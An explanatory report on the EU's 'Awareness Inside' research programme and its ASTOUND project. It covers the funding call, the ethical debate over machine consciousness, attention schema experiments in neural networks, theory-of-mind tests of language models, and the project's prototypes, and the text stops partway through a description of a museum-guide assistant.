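# ASTOUND and the European Innovation Council's "Awareness Inside" programme on machine awareness

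## Why did the EU fund research on machine awareness, and what did it ask for?

Awareness Inside is a European Union research programme on awareness in machines and other non-human systems. The European Innovation Council (EIC), the EU body that funds high-risk technology from early research to start-ups, opened it to applicants in June 2021 and picked eight projects in 2022. One of them, ASTOUND, aimed to give a chatbot "artificial consciousness" using a neuroscientific theory of attention.

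Awareness can mean much less than consciousness. Philosophers call subjective experience, such as tasting coffee or being in pain, phenomenal consciousness. Awareness in the looser sense refers to what a system registers and what it can do with that information. In *Awareness in robotics*, a joint paper from all eight projects, Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues (2024) start from a dictionary definition: knowledge that something exists, or understanding of a situation. They observe that awareness by this standard is already common in robotics. A drone that maps its surroundings as it flies would have it, as would a robot arm that detects contact with an object, though hardly anyone thinks the drone feels anything. The researchers find the definition inadequate because it offers no way to compare levels of awareness across different kinds of system, and because people often take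 "awareness" to mean consciousness. Whether the EU should have funded this research depends largely on which of the two meanings is intended.

### A funding scheme on an American model

The European Innovation Council's *EIC Impact Report 2025* (2025) puts the EIC's size at €10 billion. The EIC launched in full in 2021, after a three-year pilot, with three main schemes. Pathfinder pays for early research up to a proof of principle, Transition carries results from the laboratory towards a product, and Accelerator gives companies grants and investment. Most EIC money goes through open calls, in which applicants choose their own subject. In a Pathfinder Challenge, the EIC chooses the subject and invites proposals on it. Challenge grants are usually up to about €4 million and cover all of a project's eligible costs.

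Pathfinder built on two older EU schemes for "future and emerging technologies", FET Open and FET Proactive, and added programme managers. *Implementing the pro-active management of the EIC pathfinder* (European Commission, November 2020), by a group of experts led by Lars Frølund of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out how the managers should work. The experts wanted the EIC to adapt the model of two US research agencies, DARPA for defence and ARPA-E for energy, to European law and habits rather than copy it. They said managers should help design each programme, be closely involved in choosing proposals, and recommend ending projects that could not meet their goals. They warned that funding proposals strictly in order of score may discard the most innovative ones.

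The EIC adopted much of this. According to its *About EIC Programme Managers*, managers work full-time for up to four years and come from companies, universities or national laboratories. They look for promising themes and, once the EIC has endorsed one, publicise it among possible applicants. They then work with outside evaluators to select a portfolio, a set of projects that the EIC manages as a whole. They also draw up a common roadmap with the winners.

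Managers had some power over researchers. The 7 January draft of the European Commission's *EIC Work Programme 2021* (2021) allowed a manager to propose new objectives for a portfolio after consulting its members. The EIC could then ask a project to change its objectives to match. If the two sides failed to agree, the EIC could suspend or terminate the grant.

### How the theme arose

Awareness Inside was one of five Pathfinder Challenges in 2021. The others concerned devices that measure and stimulate brain tissue, cell and gene therapy, green hydrogen, and engineered living materials. Those four fields had industries or clinics that could use the results, but awareness had no agreed definition and no market.

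The European Commission's *EIC Work Programme 2021* (2020), a draft of 27 November 2020 that officials sent to national experts for comment, already contained the theme nearly word for word. The conditions changed in the seven months before the call opened. In November, the general rules still allowed a single organisation to apply, and the budget line for the theme read "EUR XX million". By the January draft, the Commission had restricted the challenge to collaborative projects with at least three partners. The published call, the European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder challenge*, also required proposals to comply with the EU's principles for trustworthy AI. Neither draft included this requirement, although both listed ethical and regulatory requirements among the subjects for research.

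It is less clear who wrote the text. The most likely candidate is Walter Van de Velde, who headed the EIC's Programme Managers' Office. FETFX's *EIC Programme Managers visions and paths under the European Innovation Council* (2021), a set of slides from a webinar on 26 March 2021, lists Van de Velde as acting manager for Awareness Inside. The EIC had four programme managers at the time, two for health and medical technology, two for energy, and none for artificial intelligence. The slides also present the guide for each challenge as a statement of the manager's vision and strategy, and the EIC credited its managers with a direct part in setting the 2021 challenges. Van de Velde therefore probably shaped the theme. But the work programme is an institutional document without named authors, and the theme's wording existed four months before the slides that connect Van de Velde with it.

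### The argument of the call

The EIC wrote that AI researchers had pursued awareness and consciousness for decades but had made little headway because they could not agree on what being aware means. It then asserted that most researchers would nonetheless agree that no truly aware artificial system yet existed, and that awareness was much more than better sensors or AI of the current kind. The second claim fits awkwardly with the first, because without a shared idea of awareness it is hard to say what a "truly" aware system would have that existing ones lacked.

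The European Innovation Council wanted awareness to become a measurable feature of "any sufficiently complex system", and it held that a concept tailored to human consciousness stood in the way. Most scientific and philosophical accounts ask how an individual person becomes aware of their surroundings, of time or of themselves. That approach works well enough in medicine, since many clinical conditions involve disturbed awareness, but it is little help with an octopus, a swarm of robots or a group of people acting together.

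Trust was a more practical consideration. The EIC cited the argument that people will not accept robots, chatbots or decision-support systems as partners unless they can ascribe to them some awareness and true understanding. It offered no evidence for this, and because the argument concerns what people ascribe to a machine, a system that only seemed aware would satisfy it equally well. Della Santina and colleagues read the call in much this way, as a suggestion that systems which "appear" aware could help to win human trust. The argument looks weaker than it did in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen months after applications closed, and people quickly took it up and used it heavily while its awareness remained an open question. Using a tool is not the same as trusting a partner, though, so the argument may still hold in some form.

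The EIC's remaining argument was about engineering. It argued that awareness is needed to understand a problem in context and to adapt one's actions to the circumstances, and that systems built on such principles should be more resilient and better able to learn and develop over long periods. This argument does not depend on any view about experience.

From these arguments the EIC derived three outcomes, and every proposal had to address each of them:

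- **New concepts of awareness** that apply to non-human systems, technology included, with some account of how to recognise or measure it. Applicants had to consider how awareness relates to complexity, to the structure of information and to perception of the environment, whether it sits in one place or spreads across many parts, and what awareness of time involves.
- **A demonstration of added value.** Projects had to deliver a proof of principle or a laboratory prototype in which awareness made a "truly different quality" in performance, flexibility, reliability or the user's experience. The EIC's examples ran from self-driving cars and critical infrastructure to support for surgeons, aids for people with disorders of consciousness, and chatbots.
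- **An integrative approach to "awareness engineering"**, meaning the tools, needs and limits of such work, ethical and regulatory ones among them. Here the EIC expected the funded projects to collaborate and to contribute to public debate.

The EIC prescribed neither a definition nor a common test. Each team could therefore choose its own definition of awareness, build a system that met it, and show that the system performed better. A good result would establish that the added component was useful, but not that it should be called awareness, and two successful teams might have measured unrelated things. Given the stalemate the EIC described, an open question was a reasonable way to begin, but it meant that the teams' answers would have to be made comparable later, at the portfolio stage.

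### The selection

Applicants had until 27 October 2021 to submit a proposal of at most 25 pages. In the two-step procedure described in the European Commission's January draft, outside experts first scored each proposal separately, giving 60% of the weight to excellence and 20% each to impact and to the quality of the work plan and team. A committee of experts and programme managers then considered all the proposals above the thresholds as a group. It sorted them into categories, such as technical area or level of risk, and chose the highest scorers from each, aiming for a consistent portfolio. A proposal could therefore lose to a lower-scoring one that filled a gap in the portfolio. The procedure favours variety, and the winners' subjects range from drone traffic to office buildings and tool-using robots.

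Across the five challenges, the EIC chose 39 of 403 eligible proposals, about one in ten, and set aside up to €145 million, according to Engineers Ireland's *NUI Galway green hydrogen project to receive European Innovation Council funding*. Business Finland's *Call specific success rates* (2025), a table from the Finnish state's innovation agency, gives the same two counts. Neither source splits the proposals by theme, so it is unknown how competitive the awareness grants were.

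Eight of the 39 winning projects were in Awareness Inside. The European Innovation Council's list of winners, *EIC Pathfinder Challenges*, gives each project's coordinator and recommended grant.

| Project | Coordinator | Country | Months | Recommended grant (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTOUND | Indeep AI | Spain | 36 | 3.33 |
| METATOOL | Universidad Politécnica de Madrid | Spain | 48 | 3.99 |
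| VALAWAI | Spanish National Research Council | Spain | 48 | 3.93 |
| SUSTAIN | Aalto University | Finland | 42 | 2.55 |
| EMERGE | University of Pisa | Italy | 48 | 3.64 |
| SYMBIOTIK | University of Luxembourg | Luxembourg | 48 | 3.99 |
| CAVAA | Radboud University | Netherlands | 48 | 3.96 |
| SymAware | Newcastle University | United Kingdom | 36 | 3.98 |

ASTOUND was the only one of the eight projects coordinated by a company, and its grant was the second smallest. The recommended grants total €29.4 million, a fifth of the money for the five challenges. *Awareness inside*, the European Innovation Council's current portfolio page, lists a total budget of €27 million for the same eight projects, with no explanation of the difference. Recommended grants are provisional until both sides sign. British partners may also explain part of the difference, since the United Kingdom did not join the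 EU's research programme until 2024 and its government funded many British participants in the meantime, but this is a guess.

The portfolio started work in October 2022. Della Santina and colleagues describe the call as "nonrecurring", but the wider scheme it belonged to has continued. The European Innovation Council's *EIC awards €118 million to 30 breakthrough research projects* (2026) reports a further round of Pathfinder Challenges in April 2026.

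### The case against funding it

In 2018, three years before the call, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger wrote a paper for the European Parliament's research service recommending that the EU ban all research on its territory that aims to create, or risks creating, "synthetic phenomenology", meaning phenomenal consciousness in an artificial system. In 2021, he extended the proposal to a worldwide moratorium until 2050.

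Metzinger argues that a system with experiences might have bad ones, and that because engineers can copy software at will, a single mistake could multiply suffering on an enormous scale. Nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to tell which systems would suffer, or to show that a given design is safe. Metzinger holds that researchers have no right to take the risk while they know so little. He also lists conditions that a being must meet in order to suffer, and one of them is a conscious model of itself. His argument therefore comes close to applying to projects like ASTOUND, which planned to give a machine a model of its own attention.

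The EIC's requirement on trustworthy AI does little to address Metzinger's fear that AI systems could be in distress. Its principles come from guidelines published in 2019 by a European Commission expert group that included Metzinger. They cover human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and the good of society. These principles protect the people whom an AI system affects, so a chatbot could satisfy all of them and still be in distress if Metzinger's fear is justified. The call's requirement for work on ethical limits is more relevant, but it placed that work inside the projects that were building the systems, whereas a moratorium would require the ethical question to be answered first. When the projects were well under way, Della Santina and colleagues still listed as an open question whether it is ethical to give artificial agents awareness at all.

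A better defence is that the programme never needed phenomenal consciousness. *Just aware enough* (2026) develops the idea that awareness is a separate subject, and a more workable one for AI and robotics. Consciousness seems to be all or nothing, whereas it makes sense to describe a system as more or less aware. Evaluators can therefore profile what a robot is aware of, and how well, and compare it with other robots without having to decide whether it has experiences. This is a sufficient defence of much of what the EIC funded, since improving how a drone tracks nearby aircraft and its own uncertainty gives no new reason to think that it feels something.

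The defence weakens as the functions come closer to those that theories of consciousness single out. Many philosophers and neuroscientists think that experience consists in performing the right functions. If they are correct, engineers who leave experience aside could still produce it without intending to, and Metzinger's ban would cover research that only risks doing so. The EIC's wording does little to support the defence, since its call switches between "awareness" and "consciousness" and nowhere excludes experience from its scope.

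ASTOUND is the hardest of the eight to defend in this way. In the joint paper, its researchers use "awareness" and "artificial consciousness" mostly interchangeably. Their working definition is functional and requires an agent to predict where its own attention and that of others will go next, and to be able to report on it. But they chose that function because, according to the theory they adopted, subjective awareness in people results from a model of attention. If the theory is right, the project was trying to build the mechanism behind people's conviction that they have experiences, whereas if it is wrong, a working model in a chatbot is a piece of engineering that does not raise Metzinger's worry.

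## What did ASTOUND propose, and did an attention schema help?

ASTOUND's central question was whether a chatbot would converse better if it had a model of its own attention. Indeep AI was to build the model with Michael Graziano, the Princeton neuroscientist whose theory the project adopted. The project's first-year report, *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, describes the other partners' work. Engineers at Universidad Politécnica de Madrid supplied dialogue data, chatbot software and automatic ways of scoring conversations. University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf worked on tests of consciousness for people and chatbots, starting with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. École Normale Supérieure in Paris looked for bias in language models.

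Official records differ on who coordinated the project. The European Innovation Council named Indeep AI in its 2022 list of winners, but Universidad Politécnica de Madrid's *Professional Profile* (2025) of Luis Fernando D'Haro, a specialist in dialogue systems, lists him as coordinator for the project's full term, from December 2022 to November 2025. The university therefore seems to have taken over between the selection and the start of work, though neither document gives a reason. Indeep AI kept the central task of designing the attention schema. D'Haro's *ASTOUND meeting on Jan 18, 2023* (2023) describes a planning session where a team led by Indeep AI's Guido Manzi presented a design and Graziano commented on how it related to the theory.

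### Attention schema theory

Graziano's attention schema theory (AST) starts from attention as a physical process. The brain receives more signals than it can process in depth, so it gives some of them more resources than others. Engineers have long held that a good controller contains a model of what it controls. The brain appears to follow this rule by keeping a body schema, a rough running model of where the limbs are and how they move. Bolotta and Dumas (2021), in *Social Neuro AI*, explain the attention schema by analogy with the body schema, as a simplified model of attention that helps the brain predict and control where attention goes.

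Graziano also uses the attention schema to explain consciousness. Because it is made for control, the schema can leave out neurons and competing signals, just as the body schema leaves out muscle fibres. In his account, the attention schema represents attention as a kind of inner grasp of things, with no physical mechanism. When people say they are aware of an apple, they are reporting what the schema contains.

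Two predictions follow. The first is that a system without an attention schema can still attend, but controls its attention less well. The second is that an attention schema should also help in dealing with others, because the brain uses the same machinery to model other people's attention. Graziano's team had already tested the first prediction in a small neural network that moved a spotlight of attention to follow and catch a moving object. The network did far better with a simple attention schema than without one.

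ASTOUND extends the idea to language, predicting on a page of its website that an attention schema will "unambiguously improve" a virtual agent's performance in understanding natural language. Elsewhere, the page lists the expected gains as a better choice of register, better adaptation to the other speaker and more coherence over a long conversation. A system could improve in one of these abilities without improving in the others. The design described in CORDIS's *A new way to bring consciousness to AI* combined the attention layers of an existing neural network, a long-term memory, and an attention schema to guide the agent's decisions.

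### How a transformer attends

The networks behind today's chatbots are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and images into small patches. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The network divides the scores by the square root of *d*, the length of a key, to keep them in a workable range. A function called softmax then turns them into positive weights that add up to one, and each token receives the weighted average of the values:

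Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Attention in Graziano's theory and attention in a transformer have little in common as mechanisms, but both give some information more influence on what happens next. ASTOUND relied on this resemblance. A standard transformer has no separate component that describes or predicts its own attention weights.

### ASAC, an attention schema for transformers

Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, added such a component. Their module works on the scores before softmax:

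1. An encoder, made of two small network layers, compresses the query-key scores into a shorter code.
2. The module compares this code with the entries in a codebook, a learned list of standard codes, and replaces it with the nearest entry.
3. A decoder, also of two layers, expands the entry into a full set of scores.
4. The module adds the rebuilt scores to the original ones, and softmax turns the sums into attention weights.

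The codebook had between 64 and 1,024 entries in the image experiments, so the network had to sort its many patterns of attention into a limited number of types. Saxena and colleagues regard these types as attention schemas.

They trained the whole network to minimise a combined loss, a measure of total error:

L = L_task + λ (L_recon + L_VQ)

L_task is the error on the job itself, such as naming the object in a picture. L_recon is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt scores. L_VQ measures how far the encoder's code *z* lies from the chosen codebook entry *e*:

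L_VQ = ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β ‖z − sg[e]‖²

The symbol sg means that training treats the bracketed quantity as fixed, so one half of the formula pulls the entry towards the code and the other pulls the code towards the entry. Saxena and colleagues set β to 1 and λ to 0.01.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one image patch has attention scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for three patches. Softmax alone would give them 66%, 24% and 10% of the attention. The module's encoder compresses the scores to (0.9, 0.2), and the nearest codebook entry is (1.0, 0.0). The decoder expands that entry to 1.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Adding these to the original scores gives 3.8, 1.4 and 0.3, which softmax turns into weights of 89%, 8% and 3%. L_recon is about 0.14 and L_VQ is 0.10. If the task loss is 0.50, the total loss is 0.50 + 0.01 × (0.14 + 0.10), or roughly 0.502.

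Because λ is so small, training puts little pressure on the network to model its attention accurately if a distorted version helps with the task. A perfect reconstruction would double every score, which would concentrate attention on the highest-scoring patches whether or not the codebook had captured anything of interest.

ASAC is also a simplified version of the attention schema Graziano describes. It rebuilds the attention scores that the network has just computed, whereas an attention schema should predict how attention will change. ASTOUND's own definition of artificial consciousness requires a model of other agents' attention and an ability to report on it, and ASAC has neither.

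ASAC's link to ASTOUND is close but informal. Saxena and colleagues give no funding statement or acknowledgements, and the project's official publication list on CORDIS, *Improving social competences of virtual agents through artificial consciousness*, omits their paper. But one of the paper's five authors is Manzi, whom ASTOUND's *Partners* lists under the company Alien Technology Transfer. Manzi and two co-authors give e-mail addresses that appear to belong to that company. The first-year report also describes Indeep AI working with Graziano on an attention schema for transformers, so ASAC probably came out of that work.

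### What ASAC improved

Most of the tests involved images. Saxena and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with and without ASAC, usually three times from different random starting points, or seeds. The transformers with ASAC learned faster and classified more accurately on nearly all the standard image collections they tried. Saxena and colleagues also trained single models on several tasks at once, with a number in the input indicating the task. The table compares the plain transformer with the ASAC version that received the task number in the same way.

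| Images | Plain transformer, accuracy (%) | ASAC, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 78.66 ± 0.83 | 96.71 ± 1.28 |
| Sort-of-CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 63.15 ± 7.39 | 67.08 ± 2.84 |
| CIFAR10 and SVHN (objects and house numbers) | 85.94 ± 1.72 | 86.58 ± 0.64 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.78 ± 0.40 | 97.17 ± 0.13 |
| ODIR-5K (eye disease) | 83.44 ± 0.01 | 83.46 ± 0.01 |

The largest gain was on Triangles, where accuracy rose from 78.7% to 96.7%, far too large a rise to be explained by the choice of seeds. Each image in this task shows three clusters of dots, and the model must say either whether they form an equilateral triangle or whether most of them lie in the upper half. The other gains are small, and results on Sort-of-CLEVR varied so much between runs that little can be concluded from three seeds. When the researchers fed the task number to ASAC's decoder instead, accuracy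 on eye disease fell to 75.6%, well below that of the plain transformer.

Saxena and colleagues widened the plain transformers until they had almost as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) as the ASAC models, so size does not explain the gains on images. But they did not compare ASAC with an equally large module that lacked a codebook, so their results show that the module helped, but not whether it helped by modelling attention.

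Saxena and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the codebook. A model trained on both everyday objects and house numbers used significantly different codes for the two tasks, while a model trained on eight eye diseases used much the same codes for all of them. They interpret this as efficient allocation of mental resources. But the codes may simply have reflected how the images looked, since pictures of everyday objects differ from pictures of house numbers, while all eight disease tasks used photographs of eyes.

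ASAC withstood some attacks better than the plain transformer and others worse. Attackers can fool an image classifier by changing the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases its error. Under a one-step attack, ASAC did worse than the plain transformer on CIFAR10 at every strength, and better on pictures of clothing. On two other image collections, it did better against weak attacks and worse against strong ones. Under an attack that repeats the step many times, it did better on all four collections.

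The language tests bear most directly on ASTOUND's hypothesis. Saxena and colleagues put ASAC in the last layer of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and fine-tuned it on six tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark, using five random seeds. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.4%. On STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, the correlation with human ratings went from 0.864 to 0.865, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.58). Gains on the other four tasks were less than one percentage point.

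Even the RTE result is hard to interpret. As Saxena and colleagues describe the set-up, the plain model's last layer started from random numbers, while the ASAC model kept its trained weights in every layer and had the new module added. This would have given the ASAC model an advantage, which should matter most when there is little training data. RTE is the smallest of the six tasks, with about 2,500 training examples. The description may just contain a mistake, but the list of settings adds to the doubt because it gives codebook sizes for the plain model, which should have no codebook. The claim of nearly equal parameter counts covers only the image experiments.

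Some of the statistics also look wrong. For SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, Saxena and colleagues report a gain from 89.9% to 90.5% with p = 0.0001. If the spreads they give are standard deviations over five runs, an ordinary t-test gives p of about 0.2. The RTE gain is significant on the same test, with p of about 0.002, but it amounts to about ten more correct answers out of 277.

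### Does an attention schema help agents to deal with each other?

Conversation is social, so Graziano's second prediction matters more for a chatbot than accuracy on pictures. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, using teams of simulated agents in two games. In one, the agents had to avoid randomly moving ghosts, and in the other they cleaned a maze together.

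Liu and colleagues built five kinds of agent. One had attention alone. Three others had an extra network with a memory, placed before the attention mechanism, after it or alongside it. In the fifth, modelled on AST, the extra network learned to predict the output of attention and could also switch off individual attention scores. This agent did best in both games. They ran ten seeds in the ghost game but describe the results as preliminary and the advantage over the other designs as "marginal". They plot the game scores but do not give the numbers. They left for later work whether the extra network could represent another agent's attention, the ability that was supposed to explain the benefit.

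Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) took up that question with a similar design in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks, and recorded where each "sender" network attended. They then retrained the last part of a "receiver" network to tell genuine recordings from scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

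| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender with schema** | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| **Sender without schema** | 54.6% | 52.8% |

An attention schema in the receiver helped, but one in the sender helped much more. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict its own attention also makes that attention more regular, and so easier for others to read. The difference may instead come from what was recorded. Recordings from senders with a schema included the scores that the schema had set to zero, while those from senders without one contained raw scores. A pattern with many zeros could be easier to distinguish from a scrambled one, whether or not a schema produced the zeros.

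In a further experiment, pairs of networks painted a picture together. They earned a joint reward for each newly painted pixel and lost some of it when both chose the same pixel. Neither could see the other's choice for the current turn. Over fifteen repetitions, the average reward was 2.04 when both networks had an attention schema, 1.91 when one had it and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema painted more and more boldly during training, which suggests it had learned to predict its partner. Again, the schema seems to have helped mainly by making a network easier for its partner to predict.

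Farrell and colleagues also checked whether the schema helped merely by making the networks more complex. They retrained networks on a second picture task instead of the attention task, and those with a schema did no better than the others (p = 0.46). This only weakly supports their view that the benefit is specific to attention, because they estimated that the test had about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw.

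Neither study is evidence of what ASTOUND's grant achieved. CORDIS lists Liu and colleagues' paper among the project's publications, but they had Canadian funding and thank the ASTOUND team for stimulating discussions. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge the company AE Studios and the US National Institute of Mental Health, and do not mention ASTOUND. Graziano was part of both their team and the project, but the project's CORDIS list does not include their paper.

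### What remains of the hypothesis

None of these experiments involves conversation. The GLUE tasks test language understanding only narrowly, by having a model label sentences or pairs of sentences. If the claim is read in that sense, the evidence already contradicts "unambiguously". Choosing the right register, adapting to a speaker and staying coherent over a long exchange remain untested. Saxena and colleagues leave large language models, which run modern chatbots, to future work.

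Conversation is very different from the cooperative games. Farrell and colleagues' receiver had direct access to another network's attention scores, whereas a chatbot has only what a person types or says. Their larger effect was to make a network easier for other networks to read, but ASTOUND needed a chatbot that understands its user better. Being easier to read need not help with that, and the user never sees the chatbot's attention scores. The chatbot might still become more predictable in what it says, which could help people work with it, but nobody in these studies measured that.

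A fair test would add an attention schema to one copy of a capable chatbot and an equally large ordinary module to another, then have people talk to both without knowing which was which. The consortium had a similar idea. Its first-year report has the Hamburg group comparing how people respond to chatbots with and without "consciousness". Until someone runs such a test, the claim of "genuine social competence" in *ASTOUND*, the European Innovation Council's page on the project's results, goes well beyond what the attention schema experiments support.

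### Would a machine with an attention schema be conscious?

A common objection to AST is that if a later chatbot passed the test and described itself as aware, the theory would explain why it said so but leave open whether it experienced anything. The philosopher David Chalmers separates the "hard problem" of why there is experience from the "meta-problem" of why people say and believe that they have it. AST is plainly an answer to the meta-problem. If an attention schema could function fully in a system that feels nothing, we would learn little about experience from building one.

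Graziano accepts much of this description. In a 2017 paper on engineering artificial consciousness, he wrote that the theory is about how a brain comes to claim subjective awareness with such certainty, and that it does not try to explain how a brain could contain a non-physical essence. He answers the objection by denying that such an essence exists. On this account, people are sure they have an inner experience beyond any mechanism because their attention schema depicts attention that way, so the theory predicts that they will insist their experience is something more. A machine with the right schema would believe itself conscious in the same sense as a person does.

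The dispute is mainly about whether people know their own experience only through the brain's models of itself. If they do, Graziano's reply is hard to reject, because the models account for all the evidence. Critics answer that a person's pain is present to them in a way that no model of attention captures, and that explaining a belief does not show it to be false. Members of ASTOUND also disagreed about this. The philosopher Aïda Elamrani, of École Normale Supérieure, argued in a 2023 talk, summarised in ASTOUND's *The Science of Consciousness* (2023), that whether a machine can achieve consciousness depends on the interpretation one chooses.

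Existing systems do not yet require that choice. Liu and colleagues note that an attention schema can reach its full potential only if language and higher thought can access it. None of the networks described here could put the contents of its schema into words. A chatbot can already say that it is aware, because it has learned from text by people who say they are. Graziano's account would apply only if the chatbot's claim came from a model of its own attention.

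## What had ASTOUND delivered by the end?

ASTOUND ended in November 2025 with about 50 publications and two prototypes: a document assistant called DIALOGIC and a museum guide called ASSIST-AI. Published descriptions of the prototypes do not indicate that either contains a working attention schema, and the project's publication list includes no experiment on whether such a schema improves conversation.

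### A change of direction

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before ASTOUND officially started. The project had assumed that chatbots needed an extra component to become good conversation partners, but ChatGPT, an ordinary language model with no such component, conversed far better than earlier chatbots. In the first-year report on CORDIS, the team called such models a new paradigm. It set itself new problems, including common sense, moral values and handling several kinds of input at once.

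According to the European Innovation Council's page on ASTOUND, EIC support allowed the team to "pivot fast when LLMs [large language models] reshaped the field". The team designed an attention schema architecture for these models in January 2024, according to the page's timeline. In May 2024, about halfway through the project, the partners turned to practical tools for making communication between people and AI more transparent.

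Little public documentation covers the project's second half. As of October 2025, CORDIS had published a progress report for the first year only, and as of June 2026 it listed no public deliverables.

### Theory of mind in language models

ASTOUND's best-known study appeared in May 2024, just as the project changed course. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. Their team included Graziano, Manzi and Cristina Becchio of the Hamburg group.

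Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. The researchers compared the answers with those of 250 people, about 50 per test, and recruited another 1,657 for follow-up experiments. The models may have seen the four already public tests during training, so the researchers also wrote new items for those tests. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the originals.

The table compares the models' scores with people's. The numbers in brackets are effect sizes, from 0 (no difference) to 1.

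| Test | What it requires | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Predicting where someone will look for an object moved in their absence | Same, near perfect | Same, near perfect | Same, near perfect |
| Irony | Telling ironic remarks from literal ones | Better (0.32) | Worse (0.64) | Worse (0.70) |
| Hinting | Working out what an indirect remark is asking for | Better (0.32) | No clear difference | Worse (0.57) |
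| Strange stories | Explaining why a character says something untrue, as in a bluff | Better (0.60) | No clear difference | Worse (0.41) |
| Faux pas | Recognising that someone gave offence without knowing it | Worse (0.55) | Worse (0.72) | Better (0.44) |

The near-perfect scores on false-belief tests depended partly on the stories following a familiar script. When the researchers changed details, for instance by making the containers transparent, the GPT models did poorly. People had trouble too, and failed on half of the altered versions.

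The faux pas results were puzzling because the weakest model scored higher than both people and GPT-4. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Participants are asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer is no, but the GPT models usually answered that the story did not give enough information.

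Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to work out what Lisa knew, it might identify several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the most likely answer but not commit to it. They therefore asked GPT-4 whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, and it got every story right.

That was not conclusive, since "did not know" was correct for every story and a model that always gave that answer would get full marks. So the researchers wrote six new stories in three versions each, in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, knowledge or neither. GPT-4's answers varied with the version, as people's did. It expressed uncertainty in 42 of 90 answers to the neutral version, against 6 where the remark suggested ignorance and 17 where it suggested knowledge. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the neutral version from the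 one that suggested knowledge, so its superhuman score probably came from a bias towards answering "did not know".

GPT-4 therefore scored low because it was cautious, which Strachan and colleagues tentatively attribute to training meant to stop the model from making things up. Its original answer is defensible, because the story never states what Lisa knew.

GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model when the team tested it in April 2023, but it is now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The follow-up is still a good example of how a high or low score can be misleading.

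On its website, ASTOUND (2024) called the study central to the project. Yet none of the models had an added attention schema, and GPT-4 still matched or beat people on four of the five tests. This result does not refute Graziano's theory, because short written stories are much easier to follow than a live conversation, and a large transformer might have learned something like an attention schema without anyone designing it. But it made ASTOUND's hypothesis harder to confirm, because an added schema had less room to improve on the ordinary model.

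### The missing tests of consciousness

The Hamburg group intended its theory of mind work as groundwork for a test of consciousness. ASTOUND (2023) reported that Becchio had presented ideas for one at a planning meeting in January 2023. In the first-year report on CORDIS, the team named it the "Turing-Graziano test" but did not explain what it would involve. The test does not appear in any title on the publication list or in the European Innovation Council's timeline.

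The planned comparison of how people respond to chatbots with and without "consciousness" is also missing from both. The consortium may have done either piece of work and reported it privately to the EIC. A simpler possibility is that the project never built a chatbot with an attention schema, which the comparison needed.

### DIALOGIC

Indeep AI released the first DIALOGIC prototype in December 2024. The software is supposed to help people understand complicated documents, starting with insurance contracts. It draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant, suitably informative and clear. According to the project description on CORDIS, the version now in development has four parts:

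- A text editor flags passages that violate Grice's principles.
- A new document format records a text's structure and how readers interact with it.
- A browser plug-in called JedAI adapts explanations to each reader, using what the company calls theory of mind.
- A quality label rates documents on Grice's four qualities.

The description does not mention an attention schema. It also does not explain how JedAI represents what a reader knows or wants, so "theory of mind" could mean anything from a detailed model of the reader to a short profile.

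Indeep AI reports that pilots with AXA and ACB brokers raised comprehension by 30%, reduced complaints by 40% and cut support costs by 25%. Without the number of participants, the length of the pilots or a comparison group, readers cannot judge how much of this DIALOGIC caused. The company's own schedule, published by the European Innovation Council, lists "preliminary pilot tests" for early 2025 and "structured impact pilots" for 2026 and 2027. The project description also cites Strachan and colleagues as peer-reviewed support for the system, but they tested GPT and LLaMA2 models, not DIALOGIC.

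In January 2026 DIALOGIC nonetheless won €2.5 million from the EIC's Transition scheme, the most that the scheme offers. The EIC chose 40 of 611 proposals, according to its *EIC selects 40 new Transition projects* (2026). Universidad Politécnica de Madrid's separate proposal, AIDA, received a Seal of Excellence, which the EIC gives to proposals that deserve funding but for which it has no money. Indeep AI hopes to enter the market in 2028.

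### ASSIST-AI

The museum guide came out of ASTOUND and ASSIST, a five-month project that began in February 2025. The EIC paid for ASSIST with a Booster grant, an extra award to explore commercial uses of Pathfinder research. In ASTOUND's *Awarded an EIC Booster Grant*, the team promised chatbots that would use "artificial awareness" to engage museum visitors.

Guragain, Bellver Soler and colleagues, in *A Personalized, Multimodal AI Assistant for Enhancing Museum Visitor Experience*, describe how the guide works:

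1. The visitor fills in a form with their name, country, age group, knowledge of art and available time. The software turns this into instructions for a language model. A Spanish teenager might get casual language, and a retired expert a long historical explanation.
2. If the visitor uploads a photograph, an image recogniser finds the artwork in it and looks for the closest match in a database.
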